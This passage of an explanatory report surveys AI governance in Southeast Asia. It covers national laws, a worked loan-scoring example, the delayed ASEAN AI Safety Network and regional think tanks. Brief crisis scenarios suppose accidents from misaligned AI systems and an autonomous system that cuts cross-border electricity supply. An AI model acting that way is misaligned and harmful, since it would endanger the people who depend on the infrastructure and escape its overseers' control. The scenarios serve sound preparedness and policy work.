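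OECD observes that Vietnam puts more emphasis than the EU on national sovereignty and control over data. The requirement of a local contact is a modest example. It gives Vietnamese regulators someone in the country to call with a complaint about a foreign system, which is useful in a region that imports most of its AI. Few of Vietnam's neighbours have an equivalent requirement for AI suppliers.

Singapore has chosen to publish detailed guidance and offer companies testing tools rather than pass special laws for most AI. It does legislate against particular harms, such as in a 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates. Its newest framework, which IMDA published in January 2026, covers AI agents, such as those that book flights or change database records. It advises companies to assess the risks before deploying an agent, limit the tools and data it can reach, decide which actions need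 a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do.

This advice is more up to date than the 2024 ASEAN guide, which does not cover AI agents. Singapore wrote it within about a year of agents coming into wide commercial use, and a government can revise guidance quickly. The advice is voluntary, so a careless company may disregard it, but Singapore's general laws on contracts, negligence and personal data still apply to that company's use of agents.

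Malaysia set up a National AI Office in 2024 to coordinate policy and was preparing an AI governance bill by the end of 2025. Thailand's draft principles for a law include an AI governance centre and sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. Under its AI strategy, the Philippines plans to increase its high-performance computing 26-fold by 2028, but the OECD notes that it was still working out a comprehensive governance framework. Indonesia's roadmap is mostly about building up talent, infrastructure and finance. So all four governments had done more to promote AI than to regulate it.

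Among the other members in the OECD's comparison, Brunei had its voluntary guide, Cambodia and Laos were drafting strategies, and Myanmar had only begun to discuss one. Several of these countries have cybersecurity or electronic commerce laws that may apply to AI systems, so a company's product may be regulated even in a country without an AI law.

### One loan-scoring system in three countries

Suppose a company in Singapore sells banks a system that scores applicants for consumer loans using their income, past repayments and telephone bills. The company sells the same model first to a bank in Singapore, then to one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Jakarta.

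In Singapore, no AI law requires the company or the bank to register the system or have it approved, but the Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 applies. The bank generally needs the applicant's consent to use their data, and it must make a reasonable effort to ensure that any data it uses to make a decision about them is accurate. The company must keep the data it handles for the bank secure. The act gives applicants no general right to have a person review an automated refusal.

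The Singaporean bank will nevertheless ask the company many questions, because it answers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. The authority has had principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI since 2018. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate the risk of each and control that risk for as long as the system is in use. Such guidelines are not law, but a bank that ignores them can expect problems at its next inspection. The bank will pass the work on to the company by contract.

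In Vietnam the company itself must classify the system before the bank uses it. This example assumes that Vietnam's rules, like the EU's act, treat scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. On that assumption, the company must also carry out the conformity assessment, prepare the technical records, set up risk management and provide for human oversight. Because it is foreign, it needs the local contact point and may need a representative or an office. A system that a bank was using before March 2026 has until September 2027 to comply, because the law gives finance a longer transition than most sectors.

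Vietnam also has a new personal data law, in force since January 2026. Lenders need a person's consent to use their credit information to score them. If the company runs the model on servers in Singapore, it must submit an impact assessment to the authorities for the transfer of Vietnamese applicants' data.

Indonesia had no general AI law at the end of 2025, but its Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 lets an applicant object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences or a significant effect on them. A refused loan could well qualify. The data controller must assess the impact of such processing in advance. Under a 2024 regulation from the financial regulator, OJK, a business that produces credit scores from alternative data, such as telephone bills, also needs a licence. The company may not need one if it only supplies software and the bank in Jakarta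 produces the scores, so it should ask an Indonesian lawyer before it signs the contract.

The ASEAN guide helps the company design its product. The company can assess the probability and severity of harm once and, if it finds that refusals can cause serious harm, have a loan officer decide on every refusal in all three countries. This would partly provide the human oversight that Vietnam requires. In Indonesia, refusals would no longer rest solely on automated processing, provided that the officer really considers each case. The company can also reuse its records of how it trained and tested the model.

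However, the guide does not require a regulator in one country to accept a file because a regulator in another has accepted it. The company still needs the Vietnamese conformity assessment and contact point, and perhaps the Indonesian licence. The guide also includes a principle of fairness but does not specify how large a difference in refusal rates is acceptable. For example, a model trained on salaried workers in Singapore may underrate market traders in Jakarta who are paid in cash.

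DEFA may eventually make it easier to move applicants' data to the company's servers. But the treaty would have to narrow differences between members. The OECD counts Singapore among those whose rules favour data flows with safeguards, and Vietnam and Indonesia among those with more restrictive approaches. Loan applications also contain the kind of personal and financial information for which governments are most likely to use the exceptions. For AI, the Singaporean company will face national rules in each market and no single regional standard, which is also what the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada tells Canadian exporters to expect on data governance.

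### The banks' common baseline

Banks are worried that differences between national rules could make it hard to use the same AI system in several countries, and they have started to work on this problem themselves. The ASEAN Banking Council, which brings together the region's banking associations, met in Makati City in the Philippines on 13 and 14 November 2026, at the time of the DEFA signing in Manila. It endorsed the next phase of a project on a regional baseline for AI governance, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework*.

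The associations have not yet written the baseline. The next phase of the project will produce a plan setting out what they should deliver, in what order and who is responsible. The plan is supposed to fit with the work of ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance. The associations also agreed to share their experience of AI risks, both in the banks' own systems and in customers' use of AI, and to hold workshops on digital fraud twice a year instead of once.

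A baseline from the banking associations would be legally voluntary, like the ASEAN guide, but banks, unlike ASEAN, could enforce it by refusing to buy AI systems that do not meet it. If the banks in Singapore, Ho Chi Minh City and Jakarta all required the same tests and records, the loan-scoring company would have to provide them or lose its customers. A common set of requirements would also save the company money.

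The banks' interests do not fully match their customers', though. A bank wants a system that predicts defaults and satisfies its supervisor, and it may care less about applicants the system wrongly refuses. The associations cannot relax national law, so the company would still have to complete its Vietnamese assessment. Regulators could make the baseline more useful by accepting the banks' tests as evidence of compliance, but each national authority would have to agree.

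## What is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, and is it working yet?

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) is a planned body through which the member states will share knowledge about AI risks, train officials and coordinate research. Malaysia proposed it and is to host its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the network in October 2025, and officials expected it to open early in 2026. There is no sign that it was operating by early December 2026, and neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced a head, staff, a budget or a first activity.

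### What the leaders agreed

The declaration of 26 October 2025 gives the network broad functions. According to CADE, it is to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines and support national and regional safeguards for AI. A mailing list and an annual workshop would count as sharing knowledge, but supporting safeguards could be far more ambitious, such as drafting the checks that a health ministry makes before it buys a diagnostic system. Ministers and the network's future staff will have to decide how much the network takes on.

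The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) has a similar list, with more about training and partnerships with industry. Neither list mentions testing AI models, although research could include it.

Members take part voluntarily, so a government could ignore a test method the network recommended or skip its meetings. Governments as different as Vietnam's, which was about to pass an AI law, and Myanmar's would have found it hard to agree on firmer commitments.

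It is slightly unclear whether the network includes Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit. Digital Policy Alert names only the ten older members as the states that will carry out the declaration. But The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network would bring together all the member states. Leaving Timor-Leste out would be odd, because it probably needs training more than most members do.

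The network can also work with other ASEAN bodies, universities, companies, civil society groups and ASEAN's dialogue partners (outside powers with formal ties to ASEAN, such as Japan and China). These partners could supply expertise that the secretariat lacks, and perhaps money.

The leaders left the hardest decisions, on the network's operating framework and funding, to their ministers. CADE reports that Malaysia, as "lead proponent", was to coordinate this work and bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers. An operating framework would normally settle who appoints the head, how members agree on a programme of work and whether the network may publish its findings. Without these decisions, a secretariat would have little idea what it was allowed to do.

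ASEAN's leaders authorised the network by adopting the declaration, but nine months later, in July 2026, it did not yet exist as a working organisation. ASEAN's own officials use "establishment" for a later step. Kao said that July that the network "will be formally established within this year", and MyDIGITAL had also said its work would begin "once formally operational". Some accounts treat the declaration as the network's launch, including CADE's, which has "launches" in its headline.

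### The planned secretariat and council

According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, a dedicated secretariat would oversee the network's operations, and a governing council of ASEAN senior officials would set its strategic direction. Gobind said the secretariat would coordinate programmes and organise joint activities. MyDIGITAL's statement calls the secretariat permanent, which matters because a project team can disappear when its sponsor's year as ASEAN chair ends.

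The network is to support the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting and the Working Group on AI Governance, and it would have no authority over either. If the working group decided to write regional guidance on AI agents, for example, the network's secretariat could collect accounts of failures from member states, compare Singapore's framework with others and ask researchers to fill the gaps. The working group would then use this material to draft the guidance and submit it for approval in the usual way.

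It is less clear how the network's job would differ from the working group's. The group already shares research, runs workshops and advises senior officials, and the network's tasks in the published plans are much the same. The main addition would be permanent staff. The group's members represent their governments and presumably have other duties at home, so a few people working full time on AI safety could make a considerable difference. If these staff only organised more meetings for the same officials, they would add to the officials' workload.

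Singapore chairs the working group, and Malaysia would host the network. They could divide the work sensibly, with Singapore contributing technical knowledge and Malaysia coordinating. The arrangement could also lead to duplicate workshops and arguments over who speaks for ASEAN on testing. Much depends on who sits on the network's governing council. If its members are the same senior officials who oversee the working group, they can assign each task to one body or the other. If they come from other ministries, the network could receive instructions that conflict with the working group's plans.

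There is no published account of who will pay for the network. The members could contribute equally, as they do to the ASEAN Secretariat. If, hypothetically, a small office cost $1.1 million a year, each of the eleven members would pay $100,000. Singapore could easily afford this, but a digital ministry in Laos or Timor-Leste might prefer to spend the money on its own staff. Malaysia could pay most of the cost as host, but the office would then depend on the Malaysian budget and on future governments' interest in it. Dialogue partners and companies could also contribute, though money from AI developers would be awkward for a body that might have to criticise their products.

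### What it could do, and where its powers end

With modest resources, the network could produce training courses, a shared record of AI incidents, common methods for testing systems and standard questions for governments to ask suppliers. These are examples of what its functions would allow, but officials have not published a programme of work. In January 2026, Gobind spoke more generally of cooperation on capacity building, "regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures", according to *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026), a report from Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama.

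In the imagined deepfake fraud in Penang, investigators had no agreed way to send a sample of the video to an American developer. The secretariat could help by drafting a standard request and keeping a list of contacts at police forces and AI companies. This would cost little and need no new law. The developer could still decline to reply, but it would understand the request and be able to identify who sent it.

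The published plans give the network no power to inspect a company or a government department, demand access to a model for testing, or impose a penalty. It would depend on national regulators for any of these.

A hypothetical case shows how much the network could do without such powers. The health ministry of Laos is considering buying a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. It asks the secretariat for help, and the secretariat finds an experienced testing team in Singapore. The testers buy ordinary access to the chatbot, ask it several hundred questions and have pharmacists check the answers. They find that it often recommends unsafe doses for children, so the ministry decides not to buy it.

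The ministry would have avoided a serious mistake without anyone needing a right of inspection. But the testers would need the developer's permission to examine the underlying model without its usual filters. If the developer disputed the results, the secretariat could not order it to correct the product. A hospital in another member state could buy the same chatbot the following week, even after reading the report.

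Developers may be reluctant to give the network more than ordinary access unless it has clear rules on confidentiality. The think tank ISIS Malaysia argued in *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) that the network must deal with intellectual property and data-sharing protocols. These rules matter to governments as well as companies. A developer that reveals a weakness in its model will want to know which of ASEAN's eleven governments can read about it. A health ministry may not want neighbouring countries to know that it bought a faulty system. Leaks of detailed reports on how to get round a model's safeguards could also help scam syndicates.

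Too much secrecy would also do harm, because hospitals cannot learn from tests they never hear about. The network could publish general findings and share the technical details only with the developer and the regulators concerned. Publishing would be harder for systems that governments themselves use. If researchers found that a facial recognition system often misidentified members of a minority, the government whose police used it might object to publication, and ASEAN's habits of consensus and non-interference would favour that government.

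The network's functions are broad enough to include frontier AI. In August 2025, before the declaration, Kao (2025) warned in *Special Address, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that AI agents raise serious ethical and safety concerns when they operate without human oversight, and he presented the network as part of ASEAN's response. But the published plans cover training and adoption much more than severe risks, so a future head who wanted to study frontier models would have to persuade the governing council that the work was worth funding.

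### Malaysia's role as sponsor

Malaysia has done most of the work so far. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project at their meeting on 16 and 17 January 2025, which also produced the *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration*. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then used a policy centre hosted by MyDIGITAL to carry out a feasibility study and consult the other members. MyDIGITAL's statement describes the study as extensive but includes neither its findings nor an estimate of the network's cost.

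As chair of ASEAN in 2025, Malaysia could keep the other governments' attention on the project. *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* (Kasan Anuar, 2025) reports that Kao presented it at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July. While officials were still drafting the declaration, the Philippine Presidential Communications Office published a text that called it a "crucial step" and linked it to the country's support for a common regional framework on ethical AI. That was encouraging for Malaysia, since the Philippines would chair ASEAN in 2026.

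Some of the doubts came from within Malaysia. The think tank ISIS Malaysia accepted that the region needed such a network, but questioned whether the country's new National AI Office was ready to lead one. In February 2025, it argued that the office's role in regional cooperation was unclear and that the office first had to build up its expertise and rules at home. Other governments would be more likely to listen to an office that had already solved some of these problems itself.

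This criticism is partly fair, but a secretariat's job is easier than a national regulator's. Its staff can organise a joint test without being able to run one, if they know whom to ask and can judge the answer. The Ministry of Digital also led the preparations through MyDIGITAL's policy centre, so the project did not depend entirely on the new AI office. But if Malaysia could not recruit people with technical knowledge, the secretariat would rely on Singapore or outside partners for the substance of its work. The members could then reasonably ask why those experts did not run the programme themselves.

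Malaysia is still interested in AI governance, so a loss of interest there seems unlikely to explain the delay. The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, at the Manila summit in November 2026, warned against letting global technology corporations dictate how AI develops or how governments control it. He also wanted ASEAN members to keep their data independent. The same day, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia had called for closer work with China on governance frameworks and safeguards. A sponsor can prepare an office and write a proposal, but the other members still have to agree on how the network will operate and who will pay for it.

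### A moving opening date

Officials and observers have given several dates for the opening:

| Date of statement | Source | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Kao | Formal establishment by early 2026 |
| October 2025 | Gobind, in The Sun Malaysia | Kuala Lumpur office at work in early 2026 |
| December 2025 | US-ASEAN Business Council | Headquarters in early 2026, once ministers had given final approval |
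| July 2026 | Kao | Formal establishment by the end of 2026 |

Malaysia planned to present its formal proposal, with details of the network's institutions and operations, at the digital ministers' meeting in Hanoi in January 2026. If the ministers approved it, Malaysia would open the headquarters soon afterwards.

Malaysia's account of the meeting was more limited. Bernama reported on 17 January that the ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. The leaders had already adopted the declaration in October, the same month Gobind named Kuala Lumpur as the seat. Bernama did not mention an operating framework or funding, which the ministers still had to settle.

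Gobind may have been using "the declaration" loosely, to cover Malaysia's detailed proposal as well. In that case, the ministers approved the arrangements in January, and the delay since then has come from hiring people and finding money. Or the ministers may have welcomed the network in principle and put off the difficult parts. This second explanation better fits Gobind's silence about funding, and it also fits Kao's statement six months later that the network had yet to be formally established. But a minister's press statement is not a full record of a meeting, so the first explanation remains possible.

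The leaders then met in Cebu, in the Philippines, in May 2026. The AI safety network does not appear in the sections of the chair's statement on security, the economy, society and external relations, although the statement covers AI in small businesses, health care, schools and the media (ASEAN, 2026). The leaders welcomed a shared high-performance computing facility and a Philippine proposal for an AI hub for small businesses, and looked forward to an AI summit in September. They also noted progress in getting the regional computer emergency response team working.

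The omission suggests that the secretariat had not opened on schedule. If it had, the leaders would very probably have welcomed it, since the statement has many paragraphs on AI and came only seven months after they adopted a declaration on the network. But such statements don't list all of ASEAN's work, and the chair has a good deal of influence over what goes into them. The Philippines, as chair, had its own AI projects to promote.

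The new date Kao gave in July is weak evidence of progress. His Shanghai remarks on the network repeated much of his August 2025 speech in Kuala Lumpur, including the description of it as the world's first "regionally endorsed" AI safety network. The main changes were that the leaders had adopted the declaration and that "early 2026" had become "within this year". He did not explain the delay or describe any remaining steps. The date may reflect a firm plan or just an update to an old speech.

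### The position in December 2026

By early December the network was at least eight months behind its original schedule, if "early 2026" meant the first three months of the year. Kao's revised deadline had not quite passed, but the digital ministers' next annual meeting will come too late for it if they meet in January, as they did the last two times. To establish the network in 2026, they would need to have approved its arrangements already or approve them outside the annual meeting.

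Most likely, the preparations are unfinished and the network has not begun its regular work. There is no public news of a first workshop, and a regional body meant to train officials and bring researchers together would have little reason to hide one. Some work could still be happening privately. A few officials could be preparing the office inside Malaysia's Ministry of Digital, and governments often negotiate budgets out of public view.

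Meanwhile, other parts of ASEAN can take up some of the same tasks. At the ASEAN-Australia summit in November 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong supported practical cooperation on AI testing and safety standards. He wanted it to draw on Australia's National AI Plan and ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance, according to The Business Times' *PM Wong urges swift conclusion of substantive South China Sea code*. The working group already exists, so this cooperation does not have to wait for an office in Kuala Lumpur.

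Singapore will also chair ASEAN in 2027, which could help the network or leave it with less to do. Its government has experience of AI testing and could give the secretariat a useful first project, such as training officials from other members to run the tests that Singapore and Australia develop. It could also run that training through the working group instead. There is no evidence that Singapore opposes the network, but the longer the secretariat takes to open, the more reason Singapore's officials will have to organise this work themselves.

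The Digital Economy Framework Agreement may give Malaysia a new argument for funding. In its statement, MyDIGITAL presents the network as a way to foster the cooperation on safe AI systems that the treaty was meant to include. A permanent secretariat could manage the AI projects that members have yet to negotiate under the treaty, though the published accounts mention no obligation to use the network for them. Malaysia would still have to persuade members that a new office in Kuala Lumpur could do the work better than the officials who already meet in the working group.

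## What do the region's research organisations do?

Several organisations outside ASEAN's official structure already do some of the work that its leaders planned for the safety network. They train officials, compare national policies and bring governments together with people who test AI systems. They range from a small non-profit that depends on grants to a Malaysian centre inside a government agency. Officials use outside research, but the best-documented cases are studies that a government or an aid agency commissioned.

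### AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that started in 2024, works only on AI safety, which is unusual among the region's policy institutes. Edward Tsoi, its chief executive, and Lyantoniette Chua co-founded it. Tsoi previously ran the Asia-Pacific business of a start-up and founded a charity that supports education in Myanmar, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. The organisation issues press releases from Hong Kong, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists it in Manila. It is small, and its 2025 study with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, names eight people with posts at AI Safety Asia.

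AISA divides its work into training, research and convening. The training began with a 12-week fellowship in AI safety and governance, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025) describes as a pilot that would start with the Philippines and Indonesia. The description is inconsistent about who the programme is for, since it mentions junior researchers and government staff but also mid-level and senior civil servants. Junior and senior officials probably need different courses, because junior officials may draft ministers' briefings on chatbots, while senior officials can stop a ministry from buying a bad chatbot.

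The main research tool is an online observatory of AI policy in Southeast Asia. Chua and colleagues reported that by July 2025 it held at least 45 documents from Singapore, 23 from the Philippines, 18 from Indonesia, 17 from Thailand, 16 from Vietnam and 12 from Malaysia. The observatory helps officials find out what neighbouring countries have written, but the counts are a poor measure of governance. They include ASEAN texts and policies that have nothing to do with safety, and Vietnam ranked fifth of these six countries five months before it passed a general law on AI.

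AI Safety Asia has also developed RAISE SEA, a platform that uses AI to help model possible crises, including an AI arms race, widespread automation of jobs and accidents caused by misaligned systems. Leaders are supposed to discuss these scenarios in workshops and write "Preparedness Playbooks", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025). Such an exercise can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, but not how likely the crisis is.

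In March 2026, AI Safety Asia (2026) said it had "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries. That could include both people who took a 12-week course and people who spent an hour in an audience. Its first six roundtables had more than 1,000 participants in total, so if the figure includes them, they make up a large part of it.

### The crisis session in New Delhi

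On 17 February 2026 AI Safety Asia held a session on "AI crisis diplomacy" at the India AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting in New Delhi. Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The speakers discussed three scenarios:

- A deepfake damages relations between countries before anyone has verified it.
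- An AI-enabled cyberattack spreads from one jurisdiction to others.
- An autonomous system runs infrastructure in one country from servers in a second, and affects a third.

A good detector is not enough in the deepfake case. If a video shows one country's defence minister ordering an attack on a neighbour, the minister's government will call it a fake whether or not it is one. The neighbour needs an analysis from someone it already trusts, using a method both sides accepted before the crisis. In the cyberattack case, each government sees only the part of the attack that reaches its own networks, and may not want to admit how much damage it has suffered.

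The infrastructure case is the most original of the three. Laos exports electricity to Thailand. If Laos ran its grid with an AI system on servers in Singapore, and the system cut off the supply to Thailand, Thai officials would see the harm first but would control neither the grid nor the servers. Singapore could order the data centre to shut the system down, but that might black out Laos as well. The three governments would have to work out, preferably in advance, who may give that order.

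AI Safety Asia concluded from the discussion that governments do not need a new diplomatic structure for AI, because they already cooperate in pandemics and after cyberattacks. But they lack working contacts between the people who evaluate AI systems. Joint testing would build those contacts, so that testers could call one another in an emergency and compare what they see.

This is sensible and would cost little, but it assumes that each country has a tester the others can contact. Singapore does, though Laos probably does not. Wan Sie Lee, who directs AI governance and safety at Singapore's IMDA, was the only serving official from an ASEAN government among the named speakers. The others were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the Japanese science policy expert Yuko Harayama and Azizjon Azimi, who chairs Tajikistan's AI council.

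The session also discussed the argument that AI changes too fast to regulate. AI Safety Asia answers that governments regulate aircraft, nuclear power and medicines by setting an acceptable level of risk and demanding evidence that a product meets it. Southeast Asian states have little power over foreign AI developers, but most of them already regulate airliners they don't build, partly by relying on other countries' safety certificates. The comparison is therefore a better argument for sharing test results than for eleven separate licensing systems.

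AI Safety Asia had planned a more ambitious event than a panel. Its funding proposal, *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, described a 55-minute ministerial dialogue and named Indonesia's vice minister for digital affairs, Nezar Patria, as a confirmed speaker. Another version of the proposal does not name him, and the organisation's account of the event mentions neither him nor any serving minister.

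The proposal budgeted $60,000 for the session and its follow-up, half of it for staff and contractors. With about $100,000, AI Safety Asia could also help run a reception for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI Safety Asia raised the full amount, and the reception took place at the Canadian High Commission the day after the session.

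AI Safety Asia set verifiable targets for the follow-up. It planned to send participants a private memo within ten working days and hold two or three closed calls with interested governments or institutions. It defined success as three or four concrete proposals under joint development, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker. Its public account of 2 March reports none of these results, but it was published before the ten working days had passed. The session's value depends on this follow-up, most of which was meant to be private.

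### The 2025 study with Brookings

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* is AI Safety Asia's most substantial publication. Chua and colleagues released it on 26 August 2025. It profiles the ten countries then in ASEAN, plus Timor-Leste. The researchers used six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025 to decide what mattered in each country, filled gaps with official documents and other reports, and sent the profiles to the roundtable speakers for review.

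The profiles are most useful where they explain how a small government makes policy. Brunei, for instance, formed a working group of 25 experts in May 2024 and published a draft guide on AI in July. It worked quickly because it adapted principles from ASEAN's guide. Chua and colleagues present this as the advantage of starting late, but add that Brunei has little influence over the international rules it adapts.

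The study ends with ten recommendations, four for ASEAN and six for national governments. The table gives an example of what each would involve.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Make national rules compatible, without a single regional law | A guide to which national safety standards count as equivalent |
| ASEAN | Keep a variety of outside partners | Agreements with safety institutes in rival blocs |
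| ASEAN | Create formal cooperation on AI safety | A minimum standard for all members |
| ASEAN | Agree on a position on frontier and catastrophic risks | A special taskforce |
| Governments | Begin with cheap, useful measures | Adapting ASEAN's existing guides |
| Governments | Include frontier AI in risk management | Regular risk reviews in health care and national security |
| Governments | Set priorities by readiness and national strengths | Data protection and cybersecurity laws before advanced AI policy |
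| Governments | Carry out existing policies and collect better data | Secondments and internships in AI safety |
| Governments | Formalise decisions on AI safety | A central office for the subject |
| Governments | Take a larger part in international forums | More delegates at AI summits and standards bodies |

Most of this is moderate advice that few ASEAN officials would oppose. The bolder proposal is the taskforce, which would run crisis exercises, monitor progress towards artificial general intelligence and assemble a corps of technical experts to represent the region. Chua and colleagues argue that poorer governments could then leave catastrophic risk to ASEAN and concentrate on immediate problems at home. Eleven separate teams would be wasteful, but ASEAN has no laboratory of its own, so the taskforce would have to borrow experts from the few members that have any.

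To stop the taskforce from becoming another permanent committee, they suggest that it could close or merge into the Working Group on AI Governance after a set period unless the members renew it by consensus. The drawback is that one reluctant state could end the taskforce by refusing to renew it, just as one can prevent a new body from starting under ASEAN's usual rule.

The roundtable participants had different priorities from the designers of the taskforce. Close to 70% of survey respondents wanted governments to prioritise societal risks over existential ones. They had chosen to attend events on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of the general public's views. But it suggests that even people interested in AI safety wanted officials to deal with job losses and misinformation first.

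Chua and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, while the other eight countries shared three. Government officials sat on some of the panels, which may have shifted discussion towards government policy. Civil society speakers mostly discussed what the state was doing and said little about local groups' own work.

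The study has other weaknesses that it does not discuss. Officials who review a profile of their own country can correct mistakes, but they also have a reason to object to criticism. Five of the 25 speakers on the study's list were advisers to AI Safety Asia, including three of the four at the Indonesian session. Laos's speaker worked for the UN Development Programme, and Myanmar's for the British regulator Ofcom. The number of speakers is uncertain, since the text gives it as "over 30" in one place and 29 in another.

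The study is therefore a good guide to what well-connected specialists thought important in early 2025. It is weaker evidence of how policies work in practice, because nobody visited a hospital or bank to check whether staff followed them.

### Institutes closer to governments and companies

The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) is an international organisation in Jakarta. Sixteen governments in Asia and the Pacific set it up in 2008, and Japan is its largest funder. It provides research for the state that chairs ASEAN, which gives it a regular audience among officials. Its approach to AI is mainly economic. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* compares estimates of AI's effect on GDP in 2030 with an index of how ready governments are to use it, but neither measures how often AI systems harm people.

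The Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a policy centre, prepared the ASEAN AI Safety Network. It belongs to a worldwide group of centres associated with the World Economic Forum and was the first in Southeast Asia. MyDIGITAL, an agency under Malaysia's Ministry of Digital, hosts the centre and says it is also secretariat to a council chaired by the prime minister. The centre publishes research and consults companies, and also carries out projects for the ministry. Two days after ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on the network, the centre and the Forum held a summit to promote it, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN’s Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025).

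Khazanah Research Institute is a non-profit in Kuala Lumpur sponsored by Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, Khazanah Nasional. It studies Malaysian social and economic policy in general, and its senior research associate Jun-E Tan writes on AI. In 2025 Tan and Bryan Yeoh of the Malaysian centre wrote *Malaysia's role in AI safety in Southeast Asia*, which also appears on the institute's website. They warned that governments were turning from AI safety to acceleration, and argued that Southeast Asian countries must cooperate because they differ so much in readiness and the risks will affect them differently. Those differences are a fair reason to want cooperation, though they also make it harder to agree on what to do.

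The Tech for Good Institute, a Singapore non-profit that began with money from the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab, provides a place for officials, companies and researchers to share ideas. It republished the Yeoh and Tan article, and in *The Balancing Act* it published an overview of regional AI governance by Woo and Yeoh, who were on the Malaysian centre's staff. All three organisations' websites carry the same Yeoh and Tan article, which readers might mistake for three endorsements of regional cooperation. Yeoh also worked for the centre that was preparing the network.

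Organisations from outside Southeast Asia are also starting work in the region. In February 2026 the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia and three partners launched a three-year observatory on responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry (Perera, 2026, *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development*). In July the American non-profit FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore. It is working with IMDA to test how persuasive chatbots are, and has written with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency about the security of AI agents (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*). Few of the region's policy institutes could do this kind of laboratory work themselves.

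### How research reaches officials

Commissioned work has the clearest route into policy. In 2023 Access Partnership, a consultancy, wrote a research brief on responsible AI for a project with the ASEAN Secretariat and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*, by Gonzalez, Kaul and colleagues, credits USAID staff with guiding the work. The brief contained an overview of the region and a framework for comparing countries. ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap (2025) states that both were foundations for it.

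The case is weaker evidence that outside research persuades officials. Jonathan Gonzalez of Access Partnership is the first author named in the brief, and he also developed the roadmap, according to Access Partnership's page *Jonathan Gonzalez*. The same consultant therefore carried his findings from one stage of a project to the next. Chua and colleagues noted in mid-2025 that ASEAN had released the roadmap but had not yet endorsed it.

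Roundtables give researchers less control over the result, but officials can hear an argument before they have to take a position on it. In November 2024 the Malaysian centre, the Ministry of Digital and the national research programme AI Singapore brought officials, academics, companies and civil society groups together in Kuala Lumpur to discuss how Malaysia could develop AI to suit local conditions (Norhashim, 2026, *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance*). Businesses hold similar meetings. *USABC Workshop on ASEAN’s AI Safety Ecosystem* (InDiplomacy, 2025) reports that the US-ASEAN Business Council held a workshop in Kuala Lumpur in August 2025 for American companies, members of ASEAN's AI working group and officials from eight agencies.

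The same officials tend to speak at different events. Lee of IMDA spoke in New Delhi and at AI Safety Asia's 2024 Singapore roundtable, and Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* lists her on its launch panel on 28 August 2025. Since IMDA chairs ASEAN's working group, this is as good a connection as a small non-profit could hope for, but it does not show that IMDA took ideas from AI Safety Asia. AI Safety Asia may well have taken ideas from IMDA, because Singapore's government knows more about testing AI than most of the people who invite its officials to speak.

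Training may have a larger effect in the long run, though it leaves few traces in documents. Besides AI Safety Asia's fellowship, the Dutch institute Clingendael gave a four-day online course to officials and diplomats from ASEAN members in December 2025. Clingendael (2026) describes sessions on civil and military AI, disinformation and the use of AI in diplomacy. If one of those diplomats later insists on a clause about deepfakes, the trainers will probably never hear of it. (The ASEAN Foundation also teaches AI skills, mostly to the public.)

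People who change jobs can also carry ideas with them. Gita Wirjawan, a former Indonesian trade minister who now runs an investment group, spoke at AI Safety Asia's first roundtable. A former minister knows how a cabinet works and whom to call. But there is little evidence so far that AI researchers have moved from the region's think tanks into ministries and changed policy there. Fellows who return to their government posts may have more influence.

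### Did a study start the safety network?

The idea for the safety network predates the Brookings study. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, seven months before the study was published, and Chua and colleagues themselves describe the network as a Malaysian proposal. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on the network two months after the study appeared.

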